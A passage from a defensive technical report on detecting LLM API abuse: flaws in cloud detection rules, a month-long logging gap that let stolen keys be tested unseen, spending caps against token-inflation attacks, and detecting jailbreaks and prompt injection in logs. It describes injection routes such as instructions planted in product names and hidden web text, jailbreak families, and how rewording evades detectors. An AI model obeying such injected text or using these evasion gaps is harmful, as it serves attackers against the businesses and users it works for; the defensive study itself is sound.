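The rule raises an alert if the score is over 10. Elastic uses the same query in version 7 and in the revision of 25 September 2026.

A coding agent that makes 20 calls in an hour, with prompts of 30,000 tokens and replies of 600, is doing ordinary work, but it scores 30 × 20 × 1.2 = 720, which is 72 times the threshold of 10. The threshold has no effect, because even an identity that barely meets the first three conditions, with 11 calls, prompts just over 5,000 tokens and replies just over 500, scores about 5 × 11 × 1 = 55. The score therefore only sorts the alerts.

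The next table applies the rule to that agent and four other hours of traffic. Costs are based on the same illustrative rates as before, $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, assuming no cache discounts and equal prompt sizes.

| One identity's hour | Prompt tokens | Calls | Average response | Score | Alert? | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barely qualifies | 5,001 | 11 | 501 | 55 | Yes | $0.25 |
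| Coding agent | 30,000 | 20 | 600 | 720 | Yes | $1.98 |
| Role-play relay | 2,000 | 1,560 | 300 | – | No | $16 |
| Many short prompts | 3,000 | 1,000 | 600 | – | No | $18 |
| Long agent session | 70,000 | 200 | 188 | – | No | $43 |

The two cheapest hours produce alerts and the three most expensive don't. A thousand calls with 3,000-token prompts don't qualify, and neither would a million, because each prompt is too short. The relay row uses the average call rate of Permiso's decoy and the token counts assumed for it earlier. The last row uses the median prompt and response lengths on Zheng and colleagues' agent platform, where typical replies are too short for the rule. Padding attacks would often escape for the same reason, since they mainly inflate input.

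The rule also behaves differently when many people share an identity. In the parcel example, every customer's question reaches Bedrock under the role `support-agent`. On a busy site that role passes 10 calls within minutes, and a single three-call session already includes a prompt of 6,250 tokens. Whether the rule fires then depends only on the average response length, so the shop would get alerts if its agent started writing longer answers, whatever the cost.

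Part of the problem is that Elastic wrote the rule in May 2024, when 5,000 tokens was a long prompt. By late 2025 the average OpenRouter request, including the answer, was longer than that. Raising the prompt condition to 100,000 tokens would stop the rule from flagging the coding agent and most other ordinary work, but it would also make the rule miss more of the thefts it can still catch. Calculating each identity's total spending from its token counts and token prices would avoid this trade-off.

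### A baseline that includes the spike

A rule can also compare an identity's responses with one another. Splunk's *AWS Bedrock Claude excessive use of tokens* calculates the average length of each identity's responses and their standard deviation, a measure of how much the lengths vary. It flags an identity if its longest response is more than two standard deviations above its average.

Splunk calls this a historical baseline, but by default the search covers only one hour, so a spike in that hour is part of the baseline it has to exceed. If a thief's 50 responses are all 4,000 tokens long, the standard deviation is zero, the longest response equals the average, and the rule doesn't match.

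Busy identities match too easily. If response lengths followed a bell curve, about one in 44 would be more than two standard deviations above the average. An identity with 30 calls in the hour would have about an even chance of at least one such response, and one with 100 calls would have about a 90% chance. Real response lengths don't follow a bell curve, so these figures are only a guide. An identity with five calls or fewer can't match, although Splunk names identities with few calls as a likely source of false alerts. The largest of n values can be at most (n − 1)/√n standard deviations above their average, which is 1.79 for five values and 2.04 for six.

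Comparing the last hour with the previous 30 days would fix the first problem. Requiring several unusually long responses instead of one would reduce the second.

### Blocked content

Bedrock customers can set up *guardrails*, filters that block chosen kinds of content in prompts and responses. Elastic's *AWS Bedrock Guardrails Detected Multiple Violations by a Single User* (2024) matches when an identity triggers them more than once with the same model in the same account. The rule's query doesn't use a session ID, although its full name includes "Over a Session". If two of the shop's customers each had one message blocked, the rule would flag the shop's own software for multiple violations. To find the person responsible, the shop has to tag each call with a customer ID.

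### The rules side by side

The table lists the log, condition, time window, severity and published false positives for each of the main rules. Splunk uses a risk score instead of a severity level. A dash means the published description gives no value.

| Rule | Log | Condition | Time window | Severity | False positives listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elastic: list, then use | Audit | A long-term key lists models, then calls one | 15 minutes | High | Developers new to Bedrock |
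| Datadog: invalid parameter | Audit | Spike in one kind of failed call | – | – | Misconfigured applications |
| Splunk: refused call | Audit | Any refusal | 1 hour | Score 50 | Permission tests, role changes, outdated credentials |
| Elastic: refused unlocking | Audit | Any refused attempt to enable a model | Single event | Low | New roles or automation awaiting permissions |
| Splunk: logging deleted | Audit | Any deletion | 1 hour | Score 50 | Maintenance by administrators |
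| Elastic: logging changed | Audit | Any deletion or overwrite | 6 minutes | High | Planned changes |
| Prowler: wide use | Audit | Five of 12 functions | 24 hours | Critical | – |
| Palo Alto Networks: spike | Audit | Requests far above the baseline | 10 minutes | Low or medium | – |
| Elastic: high volume | Audit | 500 calls to one model | "Short window" | Medium | Agents, chat applications, evaluations, load tests |
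| Elastic: denied models | Content | More than three refusals for one model | 1 hour | High | User misunderstandings, overly strict policies |
| Elastic: guardrail blocks | Content | More than one block | "Session" | Medium | User misunderstandings, overly strict policies |
| Elastic: token use | Content | Long prompt, many calls, long responses | 1 hour | Medium | Authorised heavy use |
| Splunk: long response | Content | Two standard deviations above average | 1 hour | Score 20 | Few calls, document summaries, variable pipelines |
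| Elastic: Azure OpenAI | Azure service log | Ten long requests | 1 minute | Medium | System errors, business spikes |

The token rule's query can't distinguish theft from "authorised heavy use", one of its false positives, so an analyst has to ask the key's owner. The Azure rule's "system errors" could include runaway loops, which a company would want to know about even though nobody attacked it.

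### A month of failed calls logged as successes

A correct rule can still fail if the log it searches changes. *Bedrock Slip* (Brucato, 2024) describes such a case. Until 8 July 2024, AWS's audit log recorded the error code and message for invalid Bedrock requests. After that date, the log still recorded the requests but left out the code and message, so failed calls looked successful, although the sender still received the error. Thieves could therefore keep using invalid requests to check stolen keys, while a rule that searched the log for that error found nothing.

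Sysdig's researchers noticed the change on 16 July and told AWS the next day. AWS confirmed the problem on 22 July and said on 9 August that it was fixed. The gap lasted about a month and overlapped with the weeks when strangers were quietly examining Permiso's decoy key. AWS's customers had no obvious reason to suspect a problem, because a rule that stops matching produces no alerts, just as when there is no abuse.

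The error also affected rules that look for successful use. Analysts often exclude failed calls to reduce the number of alerts, but during that month they couldn't, and a count of successful calls would have included every failed test of a key. Several newer Elastic rules, including the one for listing and then using models, require a successful call, so a similar error today would make them match failed calls.

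Brucato's team also found that some invalid requests never appeared in the audit log. When a program uses the Converse call, AWS's client software checks common settings locally and rejects bad values before sending anything. AWS said this was intended. The rejection doesn't help a thief test a key, because it is the same whether or not the key works.

A company can catch faults like the Bedrock Slip by testing its own rules, for example with a scheduled job that sends one invalid request a day. If a day passes without a matching entry, the company has reason to investigate. The content log might serve as a second source, since Elastic's version of the rule reads the error from there, but Brucato doesn't say whether the fault affected that log too.

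### Logs that someone has to switch on

All the Bedrock rules that use token data or guardrail results need the content log, which is off by default. If a company installs Elastic's token rule without turning on this log, the rule has no data to check and raises no alerts, which the company could mistake for a sign that nothing happened. Elastic's setup notes also list guardrails as a requirement for the token rule, although its query doesn't use them.

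Switching the content log on once may not be enough, because AWS configures it separately in each region, the group of data centres that handles a call. If a shop runs its agent in Oregon and logs only there, a thief who uses its credentials in Frankfurt leaves nothing in the content log. The audit log would still record the calls, and calls in a region the shop has never used are in themselves a strong sign of theft.

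The audit log also has gaps. By default, AWS records ordinary model calls there, but it records calls to Bedrock's own agent service and the results of guardrail checks only if the customer turns these on and pays for them. For Bedrock's newer endpoint, AWS leaves model calls out of the default log but records requests for the list of models, so a defender could see a thief's request for the list but not the model calls that follow.

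One useful log is on by default, but no rule in the table uses it to add up spending. A company without a content log could take the token counts from that log's extra events, which follow streamed calls, multiply them by each model's prices and total the results for each identity every hour. The total would be a minimum because it would leave out calls that don't stream.

### Alerts without error rates

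None of these rules has a published false positive rate or an estimate of how many thefts it would catch. For the rules discussed here, the closest thing is Splunk's test, which runs the search over a stored sample of log data and confirms that it returns a result. A team can replay the same sample in its own system. The test shows that the search works on the right kind of entry, but not how often it matches innocent traffic.

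Elastic labels many rules with a noise level. According to Elastic's *Prebuilt rule components*, the label describes how many alerts a rule typically produces, based on data from all its customers' systems. Elastic tags both the token rule and the Azure rule "low". The label doesn't measure how many of those alerts are false, so a rule that raises two alerts a month, both false, could still be tagged "low". The label also averages over very different companies, so a rule that rarely matches at a typical customer could match every hour at one that runs coding agents on Bedrock.

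Publishers assign severity by their own judgement, and they disagree. Prowler rates wide use of model functions critical, while Palo Alto Networks rates a spike in requests low, although the spike is more likely to cost money. A team that reads only high and critical alerts would see one when an administrator used many model functions in an afternoon, but would miss the spike in requests. Sorting alerts by the money at risk would make more sense, but none of the rules uses prices. If a thief moved from the cheapest model to one that costs 100 times as much and kept the same token counts, no score in the table would change.

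The rules also follow known thefts, sometimes long afterward. In the summer of 2024, Permiso recorded strangers checking which models its decoy key could use, but Elastic didn't publish its rule for listing and then using models until June 2026. Such rules are still worth installing because, as Wiz's two cases suggest, thieves reuse their tools. A rule that detects deleted logging is especially useful, because few people in a company have a reason to delete it and each alert takes a minute to check.

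For the other rules, a team can measure false positives by running a rule over its own logs from the past month and asking the key owners which matches were legitimate. If a rule produces 300 matches and all of them are the company's own agents, the team knows before switching it on that the threshold is wrong for its traffic. This test can't show how many thefts the rule would miss, unless the company had one that month.

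## Tests of spending limits and growth alarms

A company can test an alert or a circuit breaker on last month's logs before switching it on. Zhang and colleagues designed four limits for a program to check between an agent's calls and tested them this way on recorded sessions from DoW-Bench. They fed in the token counts call by call and noted where the program would have stopped the session.

### Four limits

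The limits cover prompt size, growth between calls, the number of calls and total cost. Each has three settings.

| Limit | What it measures | Strict | Moderate | Relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt size | Input tokens in one call | 8,000 | 20,000 | 100,000 |
| | Input tokens in the session | 20,000 | 50,000 | 200,000 |
| Growth | Tokens added since the previous call | 5,000 | 10,000 | 50,000 |
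| | The same, as a multiple of the first prompt | 2 | 3 | 10 |
| Number of calls | Tool-using turns in a row | 3 | 5 | 10 |
| | Tool calls in one turn | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| | Tool calls in the session | 10 | 15 | 30 |
| Cost | Session total at list price | $0.05 | $0.10 | $0.50 |

The growth rule combines its two thresholds. At the moderate setting it is:

```
growth = input tokens of this call − input tokens of the previous call

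stop if   growth > 10,000
     or  (growth > 3 × input tokens of the first call  and  growth > 2,000)
```

The 2,000-token minimum keeps the rule from stopping a session just because its first prompt was tiny. The threshold is 2,000 tokens for first prompts under about 670 tokens, three times the first prompt's length for those up to about 3,300 tokens, and 10,000 tokens for longer ones.

The parcel agent starts with 2,000 tokens, so its threshold is 6,000, well above the 3,100 tokens it adds in call 2. In the earlier fifty-call example, the rule would stop the session at call 7, the first call to include a padded return.

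The moderate settings are too tight for many real agents. The ordinary ten-call session from earlier would exceed the 50,000-token session limit at call 9. The median request on Zheng and colleagues' agent platform, at 70,026 tokens, would exceed the limit for a single call. Zhang and colleagues tell companies to work out their own values instead of copying these.

### Results on recorded attacks

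The program stopped all 41 recorded multi-turn attacks in replays at all three settings. In a later replay with a revised call limit, the growth rule was the first to trigger in 40 of the 41 attacks.

Zhang and colleagues switched off the growth rule for one recorded session of each of the six attack types to see how well the other limits worked without it. In five of them, the program stopped the agent two to four turns later than with the rule on, and the cost before the stop rose from about 1 or 2 cents to between 10 and 15. The growth rule made no difference in the sixth, where tools passed the agent from one to another. That session cost 12.8 cents, more than the 10-cent limit, because the program can only count a call's cost after the provider has run it.

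The growth rule also flagged 2 of 1,050 ordinary runs, or 0.19%. Both had small first prompts. At that rate, a company running 10,000 sessions a day would interrupt about 19 honest ones. But the 1,050 runs are the same 210 tasks repeated on four models, one of them through two providers. They averaged just over three turns each, so they are weak evidence about coding sessions that last for hours. DoW-Bench's attacks also start from tiny requests, so the tightest threshold probably applies to most of them. An agent with 20,000 tokens of standing instructions would get the 10,000-token threshold, which is five times looser.

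A fixed ceiling of 20,000 tokens would be simpler, and it flagged none of the 1,050 runs. Zhang and colleagues compared it with a variant of the growth rule that counts any first prompt under 768 tokens as 768. The variant also flagged none, but they chose it after seeing the two mistakes. In six replayed attacks, the ceiling let through an average of 26.1% of the attack's cost before it acted, compared with 5.1% for the variant.

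The median plain-padding attack would otherwise cost $1.29, so those shares come to about 34 cents and 7 cents. The difference matters if an attacker can reach thousands of sessions. A company with a few dozen sessions a day might reasonably prefer the ceiling, provided its agents never need long prompts.

Replays can't show whether the program works in time on a live agent. In 25 live attack sessions, the program blocked 23 before the next model call, and the provider's own size limit ended the other two. On a separate setup, it blocked all 10 attacks and let all 20 ordinary four-step tasks finish. Each decision takes a few millionths of a second.

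Attackers who know the thresholds can slow down to stay under some of them. Zhang and colleagues tested this with seven artificial sessions, and one of the limits still stopped each session by the time it had cost about 10.5 cents. They designed both the limits and the attacks, and nobody else has published a test of the limits against the attacks.

### Interrupted work and progress-based budgets

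A limit that stops every attack may also stop most useful work. Zhang and colleagues ran 20 ordinary tasks of 8 to 12 steps three times each. The moderate call limit would have interrupted all 60 runs at turn 6.

They then changed the call limit so that a long series of tool calls counts against an agent only if its prompt is also growing abnormally. The new call limit interrupted none of the 60 runs and still stopped all 41 recorded attacks. The unchanged cost limit of $0.10 cut off 7 runs.

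To fix this, they tied spending to progress. The agent starts with a $0.10 limit, and a program raises it to $0.13 after 7 of 10 milestones and to $0.16 after all 10, which leaves money for the final answer. For the parcel agent, a milestone might be a successful lookup of the right order. The program checks each milestone itself instead of relying on claims of progress from the model or a tool.

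Independent evidence supports ignoring the agent's own judgment of its spending. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether five leading agents could estimate at each step how much more they would need to spend, and warn when they were unlikely to finish. The agents were consistently too optimistic and kept spending on tasks that were likely to fail. More capable agents did only slightly better.

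Zhang and colleagues compared the progress-based budget with a fixed $0.10 limit on 24 long tasks. They tested only one model, Mistral Small 4, and switched off the other three limits.

| | Fixed $0.10 | Tied to progress |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed correctly | 13 of 24 | 22 of 24 |
| Tasks the limit cut off | 9 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Average cost per session | $0.099 | $0.113 |
| Total cost per completed task | $0.183 | $0.123 |

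The progress-based budget cost more per session but a third less per completed task, because an interrupted session costs money and produces nothing.

The gap between the fixed limit and the progress-based budget depended on which ran first. Each task ran once under each policy. The fixed limit completed 4 of 12 tasks when it ran first, with little text in the provider's cache, and 9 of 12 when it ran second and could reuse text cached during the other run. The progress-based budget completed 11 of 12 in either position. Much of the fixed limit's failure therefore came from paying full price for input, which pushed some tasks just over 10 cents.

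The test also doesn't separate the effect of checking milestones from the effect of a larger budget. A fixed limit of $0.16 might have completed just as many tasks. Milestones do limit a stalled agent to $0.10, and this matters more as budgets grow. On a $50 coding task, stopping a stalled agent early could save $20. But the method only works if a program can tell whether the work is advancing, which is easy for a parcel lookup and hard for open-ended research.

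Some companies could avoid the problem by giving agents less freedom. *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* (2026) cites earlier work on software repair in which replacing open-ended tool use with a fixed series of steps cut the cost per repair from about $2.50 to $0.70, and the system fixed more problems. The paper also notes that test setups for coding agents have mostly treated a budget as a cap that ends the run.

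### Limits in tool servers

Zhang and colleagues also looked for safeguards in the code of 3,830 public repositories for tool servers and the software that connects them to agents. They searched the source files, collected up to 30 March 2026, for wording typical of the four kinds of limit. Only 71 repositories (1.9%) had any of them. Of those, 67 had one kind, four had two or three, and none had all four.

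The search seems to have been accurate. The researchers read 20 of the repositories with matches and 20 without, and the search had classified all 40 correctly. A further check of 80 repositories without matches found no missed safeguards.

The low number is weaker evidence of danger than it looks, because Zhang and colleagues argue that these limits belong in the agent's software, which has access to the task and the budget. A weather server can't detect how much its caller has spent. The scan does show that an agent's owner can't rely on the tools to enforce limits, but it doesn't show how many agents have limits of their own.

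### Caps and alerts from the providers

Model providers can enforce a spending limit on a whole account, which also covers calls that bypass the owner's software. After large thefts, people have asked for such automatic limits, and the main providers now offer some version of them.

OpenAI's controls have changed more than once. In May 2024, Willison (2024) welcomed a monthly cap for each project that would reject further requests. A later OpenAI forum discussion, *How to Set Billing Limits and Restrict Model Usage for a Project*, quotes documentation that described project budgets as only "soft spending thresholds", with requests continuing past them. OpenAI's *Spend limits* now describes spend alerts, which only send notifications, and hard limits, which make calls fail. The owner has to turn on the organisation's hard limit separately from entering an amount, so a budget set in the past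 may not stop requests.

Anthropic's *Rate limits* lists a monthly cap for each usage tier: $500, $1,000 or $200,000. The largest customers negotiate their own caps. A customer can set a lower cap for the whole account or for one *workspace*, a subdivision with its own keys, but not for the default workspace, so a company with no other workspace can only cap the whole account.

Rate limits are a poor substitute for a spending cap. By default, Anthropic doesn't count cached input towards its limit on input tokens per minute. This would exempt 96% of the input tokens in the cached fifty-call session described earlier, mostly the re-read text that a padding attack inflates. The limits are also high. A customer in the $200,000 tier can generate 800,000 output tokens a minute on Claude Fable 5, which at $50 per million comes to $2,400 an hour, twice the average rate of the METR theft.

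When an account reaches its tier's spending cap, Anthropic returns the same error type as for a rate limit, but with a more specific code. That code is worth logging, because METR's staff mistook a burst of rate-limit errors for noise. Software that retries will keep failing until the cap resets or someone raises it.

Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets* describes caps that cover one service in one project for a calendar month. Google sends emails at 50%, 80% and 100% of the cap and then pauses new calls, but calls already running finish and the customer pays for them. IT Brief UK reports that the caps are meant to take effect within minutes for AI services. If an owner lifts a cap to get a service working again, the cap won't trigger again that month unless the owner also raises the amount. An owner who lifts a cap before finding out why it triggered could therefore lose its protection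 during a theft.

Amazon's customers have had to build their own hard stop on spending. AWS re:Post's *Governing Amazon Bedrock Costs* explains how a budget alert can trigger a small program that blocks one team's role from calling models. The block covers only that role, so it won't stop a thief using a different identity. In August, AWS (2026) extended its automatic alerts for unusual spending to other companies' models on Bedrock, but these alerts don't stop the spending.

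AWS is also releasing a monthly spend limit to a small group of customers. It pauses everything in a project, so a cost attack on a shop's support agent could take down the shop's website if both run in that project. If the owner does nothing for 90 days, AWS deletes the project's data.

AWS may release a more precise control. Goldstuck's *AWS re:Invent* quotes the company's chief executive, Matt Garman, describing a Bedrock gateway that gives each user, group or application a dollar budget "enforced before a request ever gets to the model". AWS announced the gateway in December 2026, and Valora Analitik's *AWS amplía su alianza con OpenAI y presenta el modelo Ergo* (2026) reports that the spending limits are still in closed testing.

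| Provider | Notifies only | Stops calls | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Spend alerts | Monthly limit per organisation or project | "Not instantaneous" |
| Anthropic | – | Monthly cap per tier, account or workspace | No figure given |
| Google, Gemini API | – | Monthly cap per project | About 10 minutes |
| Google Cloud | Emails at set percentages | Monthly cap per project and service | Minutes, for AI services |
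| AWS | Budget and anomaly alerts | Project limit and gateway budgets, neither generally available | Budget data arrives 8 to 12 hours apart |

### The cost of late billing data

A cap can act only on spending that the provider has already added up. AWS updates its budget data up to three times a day and warns that costs can pass a threshold before it sends any notice. Google Cloud says final costs can take more than 24 hours to reach a customer's billing report, so it bases its caps on faster estimates that use list prices. Even so, Gemini caps have a delay of about 10 minutes, and customers must pay for anything spent in that time, according to Google's *Giving you more transparency and control over your Gemini API costs*.

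The table applies three delays to the average spending rates of earlier thefts. The one-hour delay comes from AWS re:Post's *How to Enforce Per-User Spending Limits on Amazon Bedrock*, which describes a method based on detailed billing records.

| Delay after the cap is reached | METR ($1,200 an hour) | Mexican startup ($1,700 an hour) | Jet Night's supplier ($125,000 an hour) |
|---|---|---|---|
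| 10 minutes | $200 | $280 | $20,800 |
| 1 hour | $1,200 | $1,700 | $125,000 |
| 12 hours | $14,400 | $20,400 | The whole theft, nearly $1 million |

Ten minutes is fast enough for the two slower thefts. The fastest one would have been over before a 12-hour update arrived. AWS re:Post describes a second method that reads Bedrock's content log in near real time, for about $15.50 a month instead of $3.50. That is a low price for the protection, but the method depends on a log that is off by default.

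A gateway can track spending faster still because every call passes through it. Cloudflare's *Spend limits* describes a gateway that checks the budget before each request but records the cost only afterward, so many simultaneous calls can briefly exceed the limit. Khan's three sub-agents overspent in the same way, and reserving each call's price in advance, as Khan's program does, would prevent this. A thief who calls the provider directly with a stolen key bypasses the gateway, so only a cap at the provider would apply.

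## Finding jailbreaks and prompt injection in logged text

Spending limits are based on token counts, so they miss a jailbreak or prompt injection that uses no more tokens than an ordinary conversation. To find one, a defender has to search the content log for suspicious wording or for the actions that followed it.

### How a text rule works

The simplest text rule searches for an exact phrase. A regular expression lets parts of the phrase vary, so one pattern can match both "write my 300-word essay" and "write my 500-word essay". A similarity rule compares meaning instead of spelling. An embedding model converts each text into a list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The rule matches if the logged text's list is close enough to that of a known example.

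NOVA, an open-source rule language for prompts, combines these methods with questions to an LLM. Its format is modelled on YARA, which malware analysts use to describe harmful files. In a post about sharing threat data, dogesec argues that storing an attack as a literal string captures only that string, while a NOVA rule records how an analyst recognised the attack. SYARA is a similar library that also supports classifiers.

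The invented rule below looks for people who use the shop's support agent to get free homework help. The numbers in brackets are the scores at which a similarity check or a model's answer counts as a match.

```
rule SchoolworkAtShop
{
    meta:
        description = "Customer asks support agent to do schoolwork"
        author = "Example"

    keywords:
        $essay = /write my [0-9]+-word essay/i
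        $homework = "homework"

    semantics:
        $assignment = "do my school assignment for me" (0.6)

    llm:
        $schoolwork = "Does this customer want schoolwork done?" (0.7)

    condition:
        keywords.$essay or
        ((keywords.$homework or semantics.$assignment) and llm.$schoolwork)
}
```

The table runs it over three log entries, with invented scores.

| Logged message | `$essay` | `$homework` | `$assignment` | `$schoolwork` | Alert? |
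|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Write my 500-word essay on volcanoes." | Yes | No | 0.81 | 0.96 | Yes |
| "I need three paragraphs on volcanoes for class. Can you do them?" | No | No | 0.68 | 0.92 | Yes |
| "Where is the homework planner I ordered?" | No | Yes | 0.34 | 0.03 | No |

The essay request matches the regular expression, which is enough by itself to trigger the rule. The request for three paragraphs contains neither keyword, but its meaning is close enough to the example for the rule to call the model. The planner question contains "homework", but the model's low score prevents a false alarm. A rule that only searched for the word "homework" would have flagged the planner question and missed both requests for schoolwork.

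Nova-Hunting's *Nova Rules Collection* includes rules for jailbreaks and injections, and a command for running a rule over a file of prompts, so a team can test a rule on an export of its content log. Each logged request repeats the conversation so far, so a phrase in the first tool return of a fifty-call session appears in 49 later requests and could raise 49 alerts. The agent's instructions also appear in every request, and if they warn it about phrases that attackers use, the rule will match the warning. Scanning only the text added since the previous call avoids both problems.

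### What jailbreak collections contain

*PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) sorts 18,363 attack prompts into six families. It calls all of them prompt injection, but many are jailbreaks in the sense used here, meaning attempts by users to get round a chatbot's rules. The last column gives examples of harmless text that a rule for each family could mistake for an attack.

| Family | What the text does | Share | Harmless text that resembles it |
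|---|---|---|---|
| Override | Tells the model to disregard its instructions | 29% | A user correcting an earlier request |
| False context | Invents a situation in which the request seems acceptable | 24% | A real professional explaining their job |
| Role-play | Gives the model a persona without the usual rules | 15% | Fiction and games |
| Extraction | Asks for hidden instructions or protected data | 13% | A developer debugging an application |
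| Tool fields | Puts instructions in a tool's inputs or results | 10% | Technical documentation |
| Encoding | Disguises the request with a code or unusual characters | 9% | Encoded files and images |

Splunk's *Prompt Injection* describes the override, role-play and encoding families under other names. The shares show roughly what the collection holds, not how often attackers use each method. Only about half of the prompts came directly from public collections. The rest are machine-made variants, which Shire and Kim added mainly for the tool and encoding families, where real examples were scarce. Their sorting program checked for overrides first, so it counted a role-play prompt that includes an override as an override.

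Rules written from such families catch few real attacks. The developer quoted in HackerNoon's *Separating Detection Authority From Enforcement Authority in LLM Security* wrote 174 patterns that caught 96.9% of a set of attacks they were designed for. The same patterns caught 8.7% of 1,000 real jailbreak prompts and flagged 3.6% of harmless text. *The Mirror Design Pattern*, a 2026 paper, reports that 75 hand-written patterns found 14.1% of attacks, compared with 96% for a small trained classifier. But 99.2% of the texts that the patterns flagged were attacks, so an analyst would have wasted little time on false alarms.

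Rewording and translation defeat fixed patterns.

Patterns can also flag a lot of harmless text if people often discuss security. Shire and Kim's simple rule set flagged no harmless prompts in ordinary test data, but it also caught only 3.5% of the attacks there. It flagged 22.9% of 1,472 harmless prompts about topics such as security training and system prompt design. They chose those prompts to be difficult, so the rules would raise far fewer false alarms on a parcel agent's logs, but perhaps not on those of a security company's support agent.

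### Injected text in an agent's log

An injection can reach an agent through any text that the agent's software puts into a prompt. *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) lists the user's prompt, tool descriptions, tool input definitions, and tool outputs as routes. Unit 42 has found live web pages containing hidden instructions aimed at AI systems.

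A marketplace seller might add an instruction to a product's name. When a customer asks the shop's agent where their parcel is, the agent looks up the order and gets back a record containing that name. A rule that scans only user messages finds nothing, because the customer's message is harmless. The instruction first appears in the content log in the next call's request, as part of the tool return. Instructions hidden on a web page can be easier to see in the log than on the page itself, because tools that extract a page's text usually drop the white-on-white colouring that hid them from human visitors.

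The same text can be harmless in one field and suspicious in another. "Send the file to this address" is an ordinary request from a user, but it does not belong in a product name. Help Net Security's *Agent Threat Rules* describes an open format in which each rule names the field it inspects, such as the model's input, the arguments of a tool call or the instruction file of a skill. The project has more than 400 rules. A company that logs each prompt as a single block of text has to separate these fields before it can use such rules.

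Detectors that work well on ordinary prose also do badly on tool returns. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) replayed the correct tool calls from two sets of agent tasks without running a model, so the tool returns were certain to be harmless. ProtectAI v2, a popular classifier, flagged about 1% of ordinary emails but 30% of the tool returns from AgentDojo, a set of office, travel and banking tasks, and 67% of those from τ-bench, which simulates customer service.

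A task usually involves several tool returns, so the share of tasks affected is even larger. If a company stopped an agent whenever ProtectAI v2 flagged something, it would stop 69% of the harmless AgentDojo tasks. Another classifier, PIGuard, labeled with full confidence a bank's confirmation of a password change as an attack. Removing the field labels from AgentDojo's records and changing nothing else reduced PIGuard's false positive rate from 20% to 6.7%.

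### Signs that don't depend on wording

A successful injection usually changes what the agent does, so a defender can look for that change without recognising the injected words, whatever language they are in.

**A tool call unrelated to the task** is the most direct sign. For example, when a customer asks a shop's agent where a parcel is, the agent may need to look up the order and check the shipment, but it has no reason to open the customer list. The shop can list the tools each kind of request needs and flag calls to any others. This works much better for narrow agents than for coding agents, which may legitimately use any tool at any time.

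A second sign is **a new destination for data**, such as an email address, web address or bank account that the agent has never sent anything to before. It is more suspicious if the destination appears in a tool return and then in the arguments of the agent's next call, but not in anything the user wrote. Innocent tasks can leave the same trace, since an agent asked to pay an attached bill has to take the account number from the document. A payment to an unfamiliar account is much harder to explain when the user asked about a parcel.

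**A refusal followed by many rewordings of the request** suggests that a user is working on a jailbreak. Anthropic paid people to try to get past the filters that guard Claude against requests about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that the testers found 13 serious jailbreaks in 695,000 attempts on one version of the system, about one in 53,000. Jailbreaks of less protected systems take far fewer attempts, but even ten rewordings of one refused request would stand out in a shop's log. The guardrail-counting rules described earlier look for a cruder version of this pattern.

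People also reword harmless questions that a model has wrongly refused. An analyst can often distinguish them from people attempting a jailbreak by reading the last few attempts. An innocent user tends to explain more clearly what they want, while someone attempting a jailbreak adds personas, stories or codes that have nothing to do with the question.

Behavioural signs don't reveal injections that only change the agent's answer. If a hidden instruction makes a shopping agent recommend one seller's products, the agent still calls its usual tools and sends no data to new destinations. To catch these cases, the defender has to examine the logged text.

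### Rules, classifiers and judges compared

A *model judge* is a general-purpose LLM that reads a text and answers a question about it, such as whether it contains an attack. A classifier is a much smaller model trained only to make this decision. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) describes the usual trade-off, in which classifiers handle reworded attacks better than rules do but often flag legitimate questions about attacks.

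The table compares results from four recent studies. Liu set each threshold so that the method flagged 1% of harmless text. Prompt Guard 2 is the larger version of Meta's classifier, and Jev is a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text.

| Test | Method | Attacks detected | Harmless text flagged | Time per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 real jailbreaks | 174 patterns (HackerNoon) | 9% | 3.6% | – |
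| AgentDojo / τ-bench (Liu) | Horizon-Labs classifier | 82% / 100% | 1% | – |
| | Prompt Guard 2 | 69% / 58% | 1% | – |
| | PIGuard | 2% / 53% | 1% | – |
| | Qwen2.5 7B as judge | 57% / 54% | 1% | – |
| Mixed attacks (Lan and colleagues) | Prompt Guard 2 | 7% | 10% | 0.04 seconds |
| | Jev | 35% | 5% | 0.2 seconds |
| | GPT-5.5 as judge | 83% | 13% | 3.9 seconds |
| Injections in documents (*When Benchmarks Lie*) | One judge, differently worded questions | 11% to 93% | 1.4% to 18.9% | – |

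Prompt Guard 2 caught most of the attacks in Liu's agent tests but only 7% of those in *From Detection to Decision* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026). The different mix of attacks probably explains much of this gap. About 86% of Lan and colleagues' attacks came from BIPIA, a benchmark of instructions hidden in emails, tables and code answers, and Prompt Guard 2 caught only 10% of BIPIA attacks when Liu tested them separately.

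A classifier's ranking in one test is therefore a poor guide to its ranking in another. PIGuard came first on BIPIA, with 95%, because its makers had trained it on other BIPIA examples, but it caught 2% of AgentDojo's injections. Liu found no overlap between the Horizon-Labs classifier's training examples and the agent tests, but its makers had trained it on similar material, such as tool returns with planted instructions. A company choosing a detector should test it on its own agent's tool returns. False positives are easier to measure than missed injections because measuring them takes only harmless logs. Liu also found that a detector's false positive rate in one agent test predicted its rate in the other fairly well.

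Every detector except PIGuard missed most of the instructions in BIPIA that asked for harmless but unrelated work. The best of the others caught 39%, and most caught under 20%. LeechHijack, the attack that makes a victim's agent do free work, relies on such requests, so cost abuse may be harder to find in the text than attempted data theft.

A judge's results depend on its instructions as well as the model. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) tested one judge on the same texts with four versions of its instructions. The version that found 93% of the injections also flagged nearly a fifth of the harmless text. GPT-5.5's 83% detection rate also depends on tolerating false positives. When Lan and colleagues adjusted the threshold so that the judge flagged only 1% of harmless text, it found 8% of the attacks. None of these studies compared a leading judge with the Horizon-Labs classifier, so it's unclear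 which is better for agents.

These tests all used collected or invented examples. In real traffic, nobody knows how many attacks there were, so the detection rate can't be calculated, but the number of false alarms can't exceed the number of flags. Cunningham and colleagues ran their newest system on Claude's live traffic without letting it block anything, and it flagged 0.05% of exchanges, which means at most 500 false alarms per million. The system looks only for help with a few kinds of weapon, which is easier to detect than prompt injection in general.

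### The price of a judge

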